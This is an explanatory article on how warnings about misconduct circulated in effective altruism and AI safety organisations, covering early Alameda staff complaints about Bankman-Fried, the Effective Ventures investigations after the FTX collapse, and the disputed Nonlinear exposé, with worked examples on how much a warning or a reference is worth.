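None of the people who gave the warnings told TIME that they had reported a specific crime, and prosecutors dated the fraud from 2019, the year Bankman-Fried started the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Former employees said they never went to regulators, according to Fox Business' *Early Alameda staffers quit after battling Sam Bankman-Fried over risk, compliance concerns*. At the time, Alameda invested only for a few wealthy people, so small investors were not at risk.

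### Contracts, fear and an agreement that probably did not exist

Most of those who left Alameda in 2018 probably had not signed non-disparagement agreements, although some people said after FTX collapsed that most had signed agreements not to talk. Ben West, who quit in early 2018 after about three months, wrote in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* (2023) that his severance agreement had no non-disparagement clause. Bankman-Fried had also been fine with West telling prospective recruits why they should not join. Another former employee, writing anonymously, was fairly sure that nobody's agreement had such a clause. Bouscal had refused to sign a severance agreement partly because she believed that it contained one. She later checked her records and concluded that she had probably misremembered, and that the clause may have been dropped during negotiations.

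The belief still affected what people asked. Nate Soares of MIRI heard from friends in 2018 and again in 2020 about bad experiences at Alameda. He did not press for details, partly because he thought a friend was under a non-disparagement agreement, and he later considered this a mistake. In 2020 he urged the friend to speak publicly and offered support. The friend declined, having already told various people in the community to no effect. A public statement of what the former employees had and had not signed, like the one somebody proposed in the discussion of Leverage, would have removed one reason not to ask.

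Fear seems to have kept people quiet more than contracts did. An early employee who kept quiet told TIME that Bankman-Fried's influence in the movement and his closeness to MacAskill discouraged people from speaking, especially if they hoped to work at one of the movement's organisations. Someone who spoke up recalled Bankman-Fried saying that he could destroy them, and that MacAskill and Karnofsky would believe him over them. West's experience was quite different, though Bankman-Fried may have treated a departing employee more gently than someone who challenged him.

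### Why the warnings mattered to AI safety groups

By 2022 Bankman-Fried was one of effective altruism's largest donors. The FTX Future Fund, which Beckstead ran, gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes in less than nine months. Many AI safety groups took FTX money. By TIME's count, about $33 million went to organisations connected to MacAskill, including $13.9 million to CEA and $17.9 million to the funder Longview Philanthropy.

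A director deciding whether to accept such a grant would have wanted to know that the donor's former managers had accused him of misleading investors. Asking around was a hard way to find out. According to TIME, Beckstead had received the warnings, but he now worked for the donor. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter that year, MacAskill offered to introduce Bankman-Fried as a possible partner. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" In *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), MacAskill wrote that he had aimed only to introduce the two men and had no strong view on whether Twitter was a good investment.

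FTX collapsed in November 2022 with more than $8 billion of customers' money missing, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Effective Ventures agreed to pay the bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, the amount its charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. It could cover this with unspent FTX money and with funds that other donors had agreed to let it use. A five-person research group that had already spent its grant on salaries would have found repayment much harder.

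Passing on the 2018 complaints might not have prevented any of this. A commenter under *Quick update on leaving the board of EV*, a post by the former trustee Rebecca Kagan, argued that rumour mills are poor at detecting fraud. West thought he could have made more of Alameda's bad accounting, but he considered it fragile to rely on people noticing warning signs and preferred checks that organisations run on every donor by default. Such checks would not depend on anyone believing a frightened former employee, although a careful grantee could have learned where to look from the complaints about Alameda's accounts.

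### What Effective Ventures published about FTX

In December 2022 Effective Ventures launched an independent investigation of its relationship with FTX. The law firm Mintz carried out dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* (2023) reported a single finding, that Mintz had no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew about the criminal fraud. Halperin (2023), writing for the Mintz investigation, confirmed this the next day and added that three of Bankman-Fried's associates had testified at the trial that only they and Bankman-Fried knew.

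The former employees in TIME's article said that they had reported dishonesty and that the leaders had dismissed it. The published finding does not address this claim, and nobody in the article had alleged that the leaders knew of a fraud. Effective Ventures acknowledged that knowledge of crime was not the only concern, but it withheld everything else because publication could reveal confidential statements and waive legal privileges. Kagan, who had resigned over how the leaders acted before and after the collapse, called for an external investigation with public results.

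The investigation also delayed first-hand accounts. MacAskill had a blog post ready in March 2023, but by his account Mintz thought it might taint other witnesses' evidence, and came close to saying it would resign if he published. His lawyers had also advised silence earlier. He did not speak about FTX at length until spring 2024. That October, Effective Ventures published an account of its reforms and acknowledged that some people had felt "confused, abandoned, or betrayed" by leaders and institutions in effective altruism.

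The British charity regulator opened its own inquiry. Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted ‘diligently’ after FTX collapse* describes a largely favourable report, but one that noted a "lack of clarity" over whether two trustees linked to FTX were acting for the charity or for FTX's foundation at any given time. Ord's two roles in 2021 had created a similar but much smaller problem.

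### How much an intermediary should promise

The 2021 complaint illustrates the trade-off between confidentiality and action. If the woman who came to Wise had insisted that nobody else know, Wise could not have alerted Cotton-Barratt's colleagues and could hardly have confronted him without revealing who had complained. If Wise had said at the start that she must tell the board, the woman might have ended the conversation.

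The woman allowed Wise to do a good deal, and Wise did not ask for permission to do more. Wise later wished she had asked the women whether she could consult a colleague or hand over the case. An intermediary can ask for such permissions one at a time, starting with permission to tell a colleague and ending with permission to tell the board, and can ask again if a second report arrives.

Readers disagreed about what had gone wrong. One told the team that it should no longer be in a position of high trust, and wanted a process that would still work if one person made mistakes. Another blamed CEA for making Wise a single point of failure. But a woman writing anonymously found the public reaction to Cotton-Barratt cruel, and said that the team's original response was what she would want if she were ever a victim. A second woman replied that she would never report anything to the team now, because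 disproportionate reactions discourage openness. If the team had to send every complaint to a board, people like these would probably not report to it.

Some commenters wanted a contact outside CEA. Chana Messinger, then the team's interim head, saw some merit in a separate team but warned that it might make harmful patterns harder to see, and that her team would be vouching for someone whose work it could not observe. A commenter replied that the case for an outsider was strongest for complaints about the team's friends or people in its chain of command. Sending only those complaints to an outsider would keep most reports in one place. It would also have covered complaints about Cotton-Barratt, who was both a friend of the team and in its chain of command.

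Wise reported that, with more caseworkers on the team, staff now got second opinions from colleagues and managers on important cases. Most work on interpersonal harm had already moved to her colleague Catherine Low, for unrelated reasons, a couple of months before the resignation became public.

In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that CEA, 80,000 Hours and its other projects would become independent organisations, probably within one to two years. The Community Health team would then answer to a board responsible for CEA alone, and no single board would be able to keep someone out of all the projects at once.

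Cotton-Barratt's ban ran until 11 February 2025. The boards required him to complete training on sexual misconduct before returning to any activity, and to appeal to them before attending overnight events or joining a workspace. They recognised that Effective Ventures might no longer exist by then, and that its former projects would then have to decide for themselves. The boards said they published as much as they did partly because those projects would not have all the facts that the boards had.

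## Reference checks: how warnings about Nonlinear circulated in private

Most people who hear a warning about someone in AI safety have only a few days to decide what to do, and their decision is smaller than the one facing the boards of Effective Ventures, which had lawyers and many months to judge one of their own members. Ben Pace made many such decisions when he managed the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace in Berkeley owned by Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong. He would read some of an applicant's public writing, then ask a couple of references he trusted what the person was like. He wrote in *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (2023) that many references gave surprisingly honest answers.

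In March 2023 two people from Nonlinear came to visit. Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz had founded Nonlinear in 2021, and Emerson's brother Drew worked there. It ran small projects, such as audio versions of forum posts and emergency grants for charities that had lost money from FTX. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had granted it $599,000 in the first half of 2022. Its staff worked remotely or lived and travelled with the founders.

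### Why Pace let them in

The references Woods had listed were positive or strongly positive. But when Pace mentioned his decision to someone else, that person strongly advised against the invitation. This person knew former Nonlinear employees who felt taken advantage of over pay and other things. The former employees reportedly would not come forward because they feared retaliation and wanted to get away from the affair. Pace found the reports vague and hard to picture.

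He heard this warning partly by luck. Applicants list people who will speak well of them, and those people can be honest, because they may have known the applicant only as a friend or an equal. Someone who had worked for Woods later told Pace to be suspicious of any reference from a person who had never had less power than her.

Pace admitted the visitors anyway. He thought the alleged behaviour was bad enough to justify keeping them out, but he did not want to ban people on vague, anonymous descriptions alone, because such a system would be easy to abuse. Woods had asked for only a week, and he wanted to form his own impression of her. In the email accepting her, he told her that he had heard a concern and that it weighed on his mind.

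After deciding, Pace also saw a thread on the EA Forum with similar complaints, including one from a former coworker who had not liked working with Woods. The thread linked to harsh reviews of Emerson Spartz's previous company, Dose, though he noted that more than half of the negative reviews were from after Spartz sold it.

### How much one warning is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows what Pace could have learned from a warning like this. Suppose that 10% of organisations mistreat their staff, and that 60% of those attract a warning, as do 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 organisations, 100 mistreat staff, and 60 of them attract a warning. Of the other 900, 90 also attract one, perhaps because of a grudge or a misunderstanding. That makes 150 organisations with warnings, 60 of which mistreat staff, so hearing a warning raises the probability of mistreatment from 10% to 40%.

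A second, independent warning that is just as reliable raises the probability of mistreatment much further. Such warnings circulate about 36 of the 60 bad organisations and 9 of the 90 decent ones, so 36 of the 45 organisations with two warnings (80%) mistreat staff. But if the second person is only repeating the first source, all 150 organisations get a second warning, and the probability stays at 40%.

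These numbers support Pace's reluctance to ban people on one anonymous report. A workspace that did so would shut out 90 decent organisations to keep out 60 bad ones. Some people might also start sending warnings about rivals once they knew that one warning was enough. If warnings came to circulate about 30% of the decent organisations, hearing one would raise the probability that an organisation was bad only to 18%. But at a probability of 40%, someone about to move in with an employer would want to hear the warning even if the workspace did nothing.

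Pace got a second warning on Tuesday 7 March, during the visit. Another person in the office wrote that they were worried about seeing Woods and Drew Spartz there. This person said they personally knew two people whom Nonlinear had treated terribly and who were afraid to speak. The two were the former employees Pace later called Alice and Chloe. His first warning had come from a friend of Chloe's, so both warnings traced back to the same former employees. Pace did not yet know who they were, so he could hardly have checked whether the warnings shared a source.

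Alice's and Chloe's accounts should count for more than one warning but less than two independent ones. Each described her own treatment, but they had lived in the same house and worked for the same people, so each could have influenced how the other saw what happened.

Anonymous online comments are even harder to count. Nonlinear later said that the EA Forum had banned someone for using fake accounts in the thread about Nonlinear, and that those accounts had made it seem to have more critics than it did.

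Details can also change as people pass a warning on. The message Pace received on 7 March said that Nonlinear failed to pay people what it had promised. After looking into it, Pace thought this was not entirely accurate. Cash pay was very small, at $1,000 a month, and the employees had expected more, but Nonlinear mostly had not withheld money it had promised. Nonlinear showed him texts from people who had talked to Alice and believed that she received nothing, or $500. The real figure was about $8,000. A funder who heard only the rumour would have been badly wrong about the amount, even though the dispute over pay was real.

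### Why few people give a bad reference

A frank warning mostly benefits someone other than the person who gives it. A recruit who hears about an employer's habits can turn down the job or insist on a written contract. The blogger Ozy Brennan, who later reviewed the dispute at length, noted that both sides agreed Alice and Chloe had relatively little work experience. Inexperienced workers probably have the most to gain from a warning. The person who gives the warning may lose a friend or a grant, or face a defamation suit. Economists call a benefit that goes to outsiders a positive externality, and they expect people to do too little of whatever produces it.

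Ordinary employers have the same problem. After some former employees in the United States sued over bad references in the 1970s and 1980s, many companies began to confirm only job titles and dates of employment. Managers sometimes say more by phone than they will put in writing. Many states have since passed laws that protect references given in good faith, but managers can still avoid a dispute by saying nothing.

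According to Pace's follow-up post, *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation* (2023), Alice and Chloe feared that if someone published their complaints and readers didn't care, Nonlinear would quietly contact their employers, recommend firing them and share very negative stories in confidence, which they would never get to answer. Nonlinear says that the two attacked it for a year and a half and that it never retaliated.

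Pace tried to give a warning himself, drafting a paragraph on 7 March for a Slack channel that the office's users could read. He wrote that he had heard anonymised reports from former employees who felt very much taken advantage of. He could not vouch for the reports, but he thought it more likely than not that something seriously bad had happened. He added that he would still invite Nonlinear, but would feel bad if he did not warn people that working with it might go badly. The draft suited the evidence he had because it told readers how little he knew and left the decision to them.

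The person who had sent Pace the second warning was uncomfortable with the draft and advised him not to post it, because it could have severe repercussions for Alice and Chloe. In that person's experience, the community did little about abuse unless it was extremely public and well documented. They also asked Pace not to speak to Woods directly. He refused, because he was considering withdrawing her invitation and wanted to give her a chance to answer. He promised not to name anyone, and he did not post the draft.

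Some people also withheld information from the Community Health team at CEA. Four of the people Pace later interviewed would talk to him only if he did not share what they said with the team, and some expected that sharing anything would hurt their chances of funding. Pace called the team "an institutionalized whisper network", which received many private reports but mostly could not use them.

### How well references predict

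Psychologists who study hiring measure a selection method by its correlation with later job performance, where 0 means the method is useless and 1 means it predicts perfectly. The usual figure for reference checks is 0.26, or about 0.19 without a correction for errors in supervisors' ratings. If references and performance both followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.26 would mean about 58% of candidates with above-average references went on to perform above average, compared with 50% of candidates chosen at random.

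Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, predict job performance better, with a correlation of about 0.42, than unstructured interviews, at about 0.19. Estimates in this field have tended to fall as methods improved. *A contemporary look at the relationship between general cognitive ability and job performance* reports a correlation of 0.22 for tests of general mental ability in studies from this century, against earlier estimates of 0.51 and 0.31. Researchers who revised many of the older figures had too little information to revise the one for references. That figure also comes from studies done before fear of lawsuits made employers more guarded, so it may be too high today.

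Better questions make reference checks more useful. In *Reference Checking*, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) recommends basing the questions on an analysis of the job, asking the same ones about every applicant and rating the answers in a standard way. OPM prefers the telephone partly because people speak more candidly on it. Structure can also reduce bias. According to The Conversation's *Will checking character references really help you find the best candidate*, reference letters about women more often contain doubts, hedging and faint praise such as "needs minimal supervision", but this bias does not appear in structured questionnaires.

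These studies mostly measure whether a boss's opinion of a worker predicts how well the worker will do elsewhere, whereas Pace needed to know whether workers' opinions of a boss predicted how she would treat others. A reference that predicts average performance fairly well could still miss rare but serious mistreatment, especially if the founder behaves well towards most people.

Still, the advice on structure carries over. Someone checking a founder could ask each reference whether they had worked under the founder, whether they had been paid the agreed amount on time, and whether they would take the job again. A warm answer from a conference acquaintance would then count for less, because the acquaintance could not answer any of these questions. Nonlinear later said that everyone who had worked for it in the year and a half after Alice and Chloe left had given it an overall positive review.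 Those people could answer the questions, but they had worked under different conditions, since Nonlinear had by then decided not to live with its employees.

A checker can also ask people whom the applicant did not list. 80,000 Hours, Effective Ventures and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have used information from such people in some decisions. But an applicant may lose an opportunity because of a conversation they never hear about. A checker can reduce this unfairness simply by telling the applicant that a concern exists, without saying who raised it, as Pace's email to Woods shows.

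### The mutual-silence policy

Pace talked to Woods in a private room after lunch that Tuesday. By his account, she began telling stories about two former employees as soon as they sat down. She repeatedly told him not to trust Alice, whom she called dangerous, and said that Chloe was "fine". Pace did not yet know who was complaining. The organisation was so small that Woods could guess the source of even a vague concern, which suggests that the person who had objected to the Slack message had reason to worry.

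Woods also described to Pace a policy she expected to follow with her staff, under which neither side would criticise the other. Pace said he opposed this on principle. By his account, Woods had hoped Alice would follow the policy, but believed Alice was spreading negative things about Nonlinear. Woods said she now gave Alice negative references and advised people not to hire or fund her. When Pace later asked Alice for evidence, she gave him texts and bank information, and he did not believe she was acting in bad faith.

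The policy works like an informal non-disparagement agreement that binds both sides. It has some merit, because a promise of silence lets both sides move on. An employer may keep quiet about a departing worker's lapse out of kindness, and will feel wronged if the worker then criticises the employer to everyone they both know. If everyone aired every grievance, organisations might rush to discredit people before they could complain.

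Mutual silence harms future employees and funders by making reference checks less informative. In the invented example, warnings circulate about 60% of bad organisations and 10% of decent ones, so hearing no warning lowers the probability of mistreatment from 10% to about 5%. If every organisation adopted mutual silence, and this stopped four out of five warnings, true and false alike, hearing nothing would lower the probability only to about 9%. A person who checked carefully and heard no complaints would have learned almost nothing, and might not realise it.

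The references that people do give also become harder to interpret. Suppose Woods tells a funder that Alice is dangerous. Woods may sincerely believe it, and may be right. But under the policy she would have said nothing if Alice had kept quiet, so the funder is partly learning that Alice criticised Nonlinear. The funder could usefully ask whether Woods would have said the same if Alice had never complained. Alice's criticism of Woods raises a similar problem, since Alice might be responding to the bad references. In either case, the funder would do better to ask for dated messages or payment records than to weigh one person's opinion against the other's.

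A junior employee usually needs a good reference from a former boss much more than the boss needs one from the employee. Nonlinear's main funder was Emerson Spartz himself, so it also depended less on outside donors. But rumours can still hurt an organisation that needs grants and invitations. Nonlinear said that false rumours had led people to shun its founders and disinvite them from events for a year and a half, while it avoided defending itself in public.

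In Nonlinear's own paraphrase, Woods texted Alice that if the attacks did not stop, Woods would have to defend herself by telling the truth about what Alice had done, which would end Alice's career. Pace read the texts as a veiled threat. Nonlinear replied that anyone may correct damaging falsehoods, and that warning the other person first is often kinder than going public. It also complained of a double standard, in which people call it brave when a junior person shares their experience and retaliation when a senior person does.

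This is a reasonable defence if Alice was spreading falsehoods. If what she said was true, the message made her career depend on withholding an honest reference. After thinking about it at length, Brennan was confused about what retaliation means and declined to judge whether the two employees' fear of it was justified. One way to separate the cases is by what the warning demands. A demand to say nothing bad covers true statements as well as false ones. Woods could instead have asked Alice to correct a particular claim, such as a wrong figure for her pay, which would have left Alice free to describe how the job had gone.

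### The decision to investigate

By 10 March Pace was thinking of disinviting Nonlinear from Lightcone and other spaces it would host. He considered announcing this, giving some basic reasons and offering to say more to anyone who had a decision to make. He also thought of publishing his probabilities for particular claims, so that readers would know roughly what he believed without learning the details. Another intermediary asked him to consult the former employees before doing anything, as they did not want to be surprised. One of them had said that writing about her experiences made her relive them and left her unable to sleep.

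Even practical advice was hard to share. In April, after talking to former staff and interns for about ten hours, Pace drafted a comment for a LessWrong thread about Nonlinear. In it he strongly advised future employees to agree their pay in a written contract and not to work for free, and raised concerns about how Nonlinear managed legal details and other people's money. The intermediary thought posting it would amount to publishing conclusions Pace had not yet reached, and suggested he hold off. If Pace had posted only the advice about contracts, he would have accused nobody, although readers would probably have guessed he had a reason for giving it.

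After speaking to Alice and Chloe, Pace thought they would be satisfied with a post that readers found credible. They feared that a weak post would anger Nonlinear without persuading anyone else. Pace could not yet vouch for their accusations, because he had not known either of them before and barely knew Nonlinear, but he believed people would take the accusations seriously if he vouched for them. He explained in *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation* that he had wanted from the first day to share what he knew, and that he took on the investigation because he thought it would be easy.

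## The public report on Nonlinear and the dispute over its fairness

Ben Pace published what he had learned about Nonlinear in September 2023, six months after Kat Woods and Drew Spartz visited his office. He named Woods, Drew Spartz and Emerson Spartz, but referred to two former employees only as Alice and Chloe. Nonlinear replied in December with more than 70,000 words. People have since disagreed about what happened while Woods, the Spartzes and the two employees lived together in the Caribbean, and about whether Pace gave the founders a fair chance to reply.

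### How Pace investigated

Pace estimated in the post that he had spent 100 to 200 hours on the investigation. A week later, in *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation*, he put the figure at about 320. He had spent more than 30 hours on calls with 10 to 15 people who had dealt professionally with the founders, and had promised most of them strict confidentiality. Alice and Chloe gave him written consent to publish on 30 August.

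After publishing, Pace paid Alice and Chloe $5,000 each from his own money, for their courage and the dozens of hours they had spent explaining their experiences. TracingWoodgrains, a pseudonymous law student who worked for a podcast, criticised the investigation at length in *Effective Aspersions* (2023), noting that most mainstream American newspapers ban payments to sources because of the conflict of interest. Pace's notes show that on 3 April, before he had done much of the fact-checking, he was already planning to discuss a payout with Alice and Chloe.

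He went through the full list of concerns with the founders only once, in a three-hour call shortly before publication. His post included a paraphrase of their answers, which Emerson Spartz called a "Good summary!"

Pace warned readers at the start of the report that he had mostly searched for negative information. He suggested that they first guess how bad the worst credible material from such a search would be, then adjust their views according to how much worse or better his material was than their guess. The advice is sound, but few readers know what a six-month search for complaints about an ordinary small nonprofit would find, so few can make that guess well.

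He also gave probabilities for his main conclusions. He was 95% confident that Emerson Spartz used more vicious tactics in conflicts than 99% of people in the effective altruism and AI safety communities. He was 85% confident that Alice and Chloe had been more dependent on their bosses than employees at any other organisation he knew of in those communities, except for some FTX staff. He was also 85% confident that they had credible reason to fear retaliation, far beyond what people faced elsewhere in the field.

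He was 90% confident in his remaining conclusion, that both employees had taken physical and legal risks they strongly regretted, suffered emotionally, ended up poorer, gained almost nothing professionally and needed months to recover. If these five claims were independent, each would have to be about 98% likely for all five to be 90% likely together. They were probably not independent, but this was still a confident judgement about two people's lives, based largely on what those people had told him.

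### Pay and work

Pace reported that Chloe had verbally agreed to a package worth about $75,000 a year but received only $1,000 a month in cash, with rent, food and travel covered. He believed nobody had done the accounts to check whether the package was worth that much. Alice told him she received nothing for five months, then about $1,000 a month for two months, and about $6,000 after she quit. She had €700 in her bank account when she left. Pace wrote that she did not claim Nonlinear had failed to pay her.

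Nonlinear replied that it had a written contract with Chloe and recordings of her job interviews, and that Pace had refused to look at this evidence before publishing. It valued the whole package at about $70,000, including about $58,000 for travel and living costs. TracingWoodgrains and the blogger Ozy Brennan both went through the reply and concluded that Chloe had known and accepted the terms.

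But they doubted that the package was worth what Nonlinear said. Brennan found that Nonlinear's accounts contained addition errors and counted all its spending on the two employees as pay. About a quarter of the spending on Chloe went on flights, a car, a laptop and a phone, which employers normally provide for work. The figures for Alice included rent for rooms she was not staying in. TracingWoodgrains, who had received free housing in the US Air Force and on a Mormon mission, also objected to treating benefits as equal to cash.

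Chloe had written in a comment under Pace's post that the issue was really the unclear terms, rather than the contract or the salary. For example, she said Emerson Spartz had bought her a laptop and later told her it had raised her January pay, although nobody had mentioned this when they discussed her compensation. Nonlinear took her comment as an attempt to change the subject once its documents had proved her wrong. The accounts Brennan examined list the laptop among the money spent on her, which fits her version.

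Alice's finances are less clear. Nonlinear says she told the founders that she had a business bringing in about $3,000 a month. If so, she depended on Nonlinear much less than Pace's readers would have thought. Nonlinear also says that it repaid some expenses late because she had not entered them in its system for months, but that it always paid her on time. According to Brennan, however, Nonlinear's own screenshots show her April stipend arriving in mid-June and her May stipend in July. Nonlinear seems to have sent the April payment on time, but it was then delayed in verification.

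The two sides also disagree about whether Alice was founding her own organisation. She told Pace that she stayed partly because she expected to control $100,000 raised from FTX for a project she was incubating, and that she quit when she learned Nonlinear would keep the money in its own account. Nonlinear says she was only ever a project manager, and that she tried to move about $240,000 that did not belong to her. The head of a magazine that operated under a larger charity told Brennan that Nonlinear's messages were consistent with Alice running her own organisation. New charities often keep their money in a sponsor's account until they become independent, and Nonlinear had told Alice that independence might come within six months. Pace told Brennan that the $100,000 was a separate grant, which Nonlinear's reply does not address.

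According to Pace, the nonprofit never legally employed either of them. Woods answered that Nonlinear had not yet incorporated and that she had assigned Chloe to set this up. Brennan pointed out that Emerson Spartz's existing foundation, or the charity that sponsored Nonlinear, could have employed them both.

Chloe did most of the housework. Nonlinear compared her complaint to a dishwasher objecting to dishes, and said her own time records showed that assistant work took about 10% of her hours, with a quarter of her time set aside for professional development. Its interview transcripts show that she agreed to cleaning beforehand, although the job advertisement had not mentioned it. Chloe said her work could take over her free time. She said that on a day off she had asked to spend alone, Emerson Spartz had her organise a ferry trip for seven people, and that when they arrived she phoned about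 ten rental firms to find him a quad bike while the others had coffee.

Someone who had spent time with both sides commented under Pace's closing notes that they too had made agreements with Nonlinear about money and roles that it did not reliably remember or keep. The commenter had resolved this with Woods and Drew Spartz without much trouble, but thought the same habits could have hurt someone in a less secure position.

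### Isolation

Pace wrote that the two employees "were not able to live apart from the family unit". They also told him that the founders had advised them not to spend time with "low value people", including relatives, partners and locals.

Nonlinear replied that Alice had spent two of her four months living and working apart from the founders. According to Brennan, Alice visited her family for a month and stayed at least a few weeks in FTX's housing. Nonlinear also said that Chloe's boyfriend had stayed with them for two of her five months, with his rent and groceries paid, and that Chloe herself had written the policy encouraging staff to invite friends and family. These accounts contradict Pace's sentence as most people would read it. Brennan thought Pace had meant that Nonlinear would not pay for a separate flat, which Woods did not dispute.

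Brennan also noticed that most of Nonlinear's evidence concerned contact with other effective altruists. On average seven people lived in the house, many of them visitors working on AI safety. Woods encouraged Alice to call her family, but she and Emerson Spartz discouraged a trip home because it overlapped with a visit from leading people in the field. Woods also advised Alice to spend less time with locals. An employee could have had company every evening but nobody to talk to outside her bosses' professional circle. The documents fit that reading, though Alice and Chloe seem to have described something harsher to Pace.

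Transport made the isolation worse for Chloe. Nonlinear had hired her for a job that involved driving, although she could not drive. Chloe wrote that when she had a medical errand in a city half an hour away, she tried to get someone to take her by looking up tourist attractions there and pointing out that a shop sold Emerson Spartz's favourite cereal. The founders taught her to drive, and she drove without a licence for a month or two. Pace thought she had risked jail, but Brennan found that the penalty in Puerto Rico was a $50 fine. Woods said that Chloe could have refused and that Nonlinear would have paid for taxis. Chloe said taxis were hard to get in the mountain towns where they lived.

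### Food and drugs

Alice told Pace that when she had Covid in Puerto Rico, nobody in the house would go out to get her vegan food. She said she barely ate for two days and then gave up being vegan. Pace published this with Nonlinear's denial. Soon afterwards, Woods posted messages showing that she had gone out while ill herself, bought mashed potatoes and cooked them for Alice, and that there was other vegan food in the house.

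Brennan worked through the messages meal by meal. Emerson and Drew Spartz declined to fetch a vegan burger one evening and ordered one the next, though Alice says she never received it. Between dinner on 14 December and dinner on 16 December, she seems to have eaten only a light breakfast and the potatoes. She was wrong that nobody would go out to get her food, but "barely ate" is about right. It is unclear from the messages why she left the other food.

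More seriously, Pace reported that Woods had asked Alice to carry "a variety of illegal drugs" across a border, some recreational and some for productivity. Nonlinear called this false, saying that Woods had asked for cheap antibiotics and attention deficit disorder medicine from a pharmacy, and that Pace had known this when he published. TracingWoodgrains thought an accurate description would have alarmed readers far less.

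The pharmacy request was also a problem, because the messages concerned Ritalin and Adderall, and carrying these drugs into the United States without a prescription is a crime. Brennan thought Woods probably did not realise this, because she offered the messages as proof of innocence. When Alice found that she needed a prescription to buy the drugs, Woods told her not to worry about it.

It remains unclear whether Woods also asked for recreational drugs. In the paraphrase that Emerson Spartz had called a good summary in September, the founders acknowledged asking Alice to bring "productivity-related and recreational drugs". The December reply mentions only medicine. Spartz may have approved the paraphrase without checking every detail, but Pace had some reason to think the founders agreed with that part. Chloe wrote that Woods told her to buy cannabis in countries where it was illegal and,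 when she repeatedly didn't, offered to teach her how. According to Brennan, Woods has not denied this.

### Threats

Alice and Chloe feared retaliation, and Pace thought they had good reason to. Part of his evidence was the text in which Woods warned Alice that her career would end if Woods told the truth about her. He also thought it unacceptable that Woods had offered Alice basic help after she quit on condition that Alice say nothing bad about Woods. The founders, however, said in Pace's paraphrase that they had offered Alice rooms with their friends if she promised not to tell those friends lies about the founders. To keep even this reasonable-sounding promise, Alice would have had to guess which of her complaints Woods considered lies.

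Much of the rest came from stories Emerson Spartz told about himself. Several people recalled him boasting about a dispute with a teenager whose popular Twitter account he had built a business on. Spartz told Pace he had worked with well-known YouTubers on videos exposing the teenager's behaviour, and that this led to a settlement of $10,000 a month for seven years. Pace had not seen the contract or spoken to the other party. Another person remembered Spartz saying he might hire someone to stalk an opponent. Spartz denied this and said he had probably been describing what others might do. He said he told harsh stories to toughen up young people who were too trusting.

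These stories help explain why someone who had lived with Spartz and heard them might be afraid to criticise him, though they are not evidence that he planned to do anything similar to Alice or Chloe.

Nonlinear said that Pace's screenshots were misleadingly cropped and that Alice had been attacking the founders with falsehoods for months. Its best-documented example is the rumour about her pay, but the texts it cited were from people who had talked to Alice, so they do not show exactly what she had told them.

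### Errors on both sides

Brennan found several mistakes in Pace's post besides the one about jail. Pace gave the wrong month for Chloe's departure and said Alice was the only person to go through Nonlinear's incubator, but Woods counted five. Pace also counted seven staff besides the founders and Drew Spartz, while Nonlinear counted 21. Brennan found at least 12 to 14, including interns, but many were unpaid and might be better described as volunteers.

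Nonlinear's reply also has problems. Woods often put quotation marks around her own paraphrases, which made Pace and Chloe sound more extreme than they had been. In one case, Pace had given his own impression of how the founders handled paperwork, but Woods attributed the sentence to Chloe and answered it as a complaint about Chloe's job.

Despite their dispute, Brennan thought Woods and Pace agreed on the general outline of what had happened. Two inexperienced people had lived with their bosses, who were also their friends and mentors, and had received most of their pay as travel and housing. Pace considered the arrangement harmful, while Woods described a glamorous life with beaches, visitors and adventure.

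### The last days before publication

According to TracingWoodgrains, Pace had already set a publication date with his sources when he first told the founders about the planned exposé, less than a week before that date. The three-hour call took place about 60 hours before publication. The founders said his list contained fabrications and asked for a week to gather evidence, but Pace and Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, refused.

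Emerson Spartz wrote on the EA Forum that the founders had expected their call with Pace to be the first of many, and that Pace "just surprised us by posting" (*All of Emerson Spartz's Comments + Replies*). One commenter replied that an email from the founders showed they had known a post was coming. Another thought the call had given them enough time to say which claims they disputed and what evidence they would bring.

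Spencer Greenberg, a longtime member of the community who knew people on both sides, saw a nearly final draft the day before publication. He pointed out, for example, that some harsh employee reviews Pace had blamed on Emerson Spartz's management were written after Spartz left the company, and Pace corrected this. Two hours before publication, Greenberg sent messages that contradicted another claim, but Lightcone decided it was too late to change the post.

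By then Emerson Spartz had emailed Habryka to say that if the post went out "as is", Nonlinear would sue Pace and Lightcone for the maximum damages the law allowed. Spartz later said he had only meant that they should wait a week. Several readers, including Habryka, had taken the email as a demand to change the text. Many people on the forum thought the threat was unacceptable, and one wrote that it had reduced their sympathy for Nonlinear by about 98%.

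TracingWoodgrains defended Spartz's threat to sue Pace and Lightcone, arguing that people should be able to go to court when someone is about to damage their reputation with claims they can disprove, and that Pace was already acting as both prosecutor and judge. The founders had also told Pace that they had documents. But even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend against, and Spartz was wealthy from his earlier businesses. He did not direct the threat at Alice or Chloe, but they could still have concluded that he might sue them next.

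### Whether Pace should have waited

TracingWoodgrains's main objection was that Pace had spent months with Alice and Chloe, two of the only five witnesses to the most serious events, but three hours with the other three, after he had chosen a publication date. More hours of research could not make up for this, because Pace could do little to check what Alice and Chloe said about those events without talking to the others. TracingWoodgrains wanted Pace to retract the post and apologise.

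Habryka thought this standard would have made publication impossible, and challenged TracingWoodgrains to ask experienced journalists. They wrote a hypothetical case together, without naming anyone, and TracingWoodgrains sent it to several journalists. Three replied. Katie Herzog said she would delay, because accuracy comes first with or without a threat of legal action. Jesse Singal said it depended on whether the group could support its denials, and that he would press it for specifics, which it should be able to provide fairly quickly. Helen Lewis of *The Atlantic* would have been wary of promising sources a date at all, but called the request for more time a judgement call, since people sometimes use the delay to get their own version out first. Herzog and Singal were TracingWoodgrains's employers, though none of the three knew which case the question was based on. The replies support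 checking disputed claims before publication, but only Herzog clearly advised waiting.

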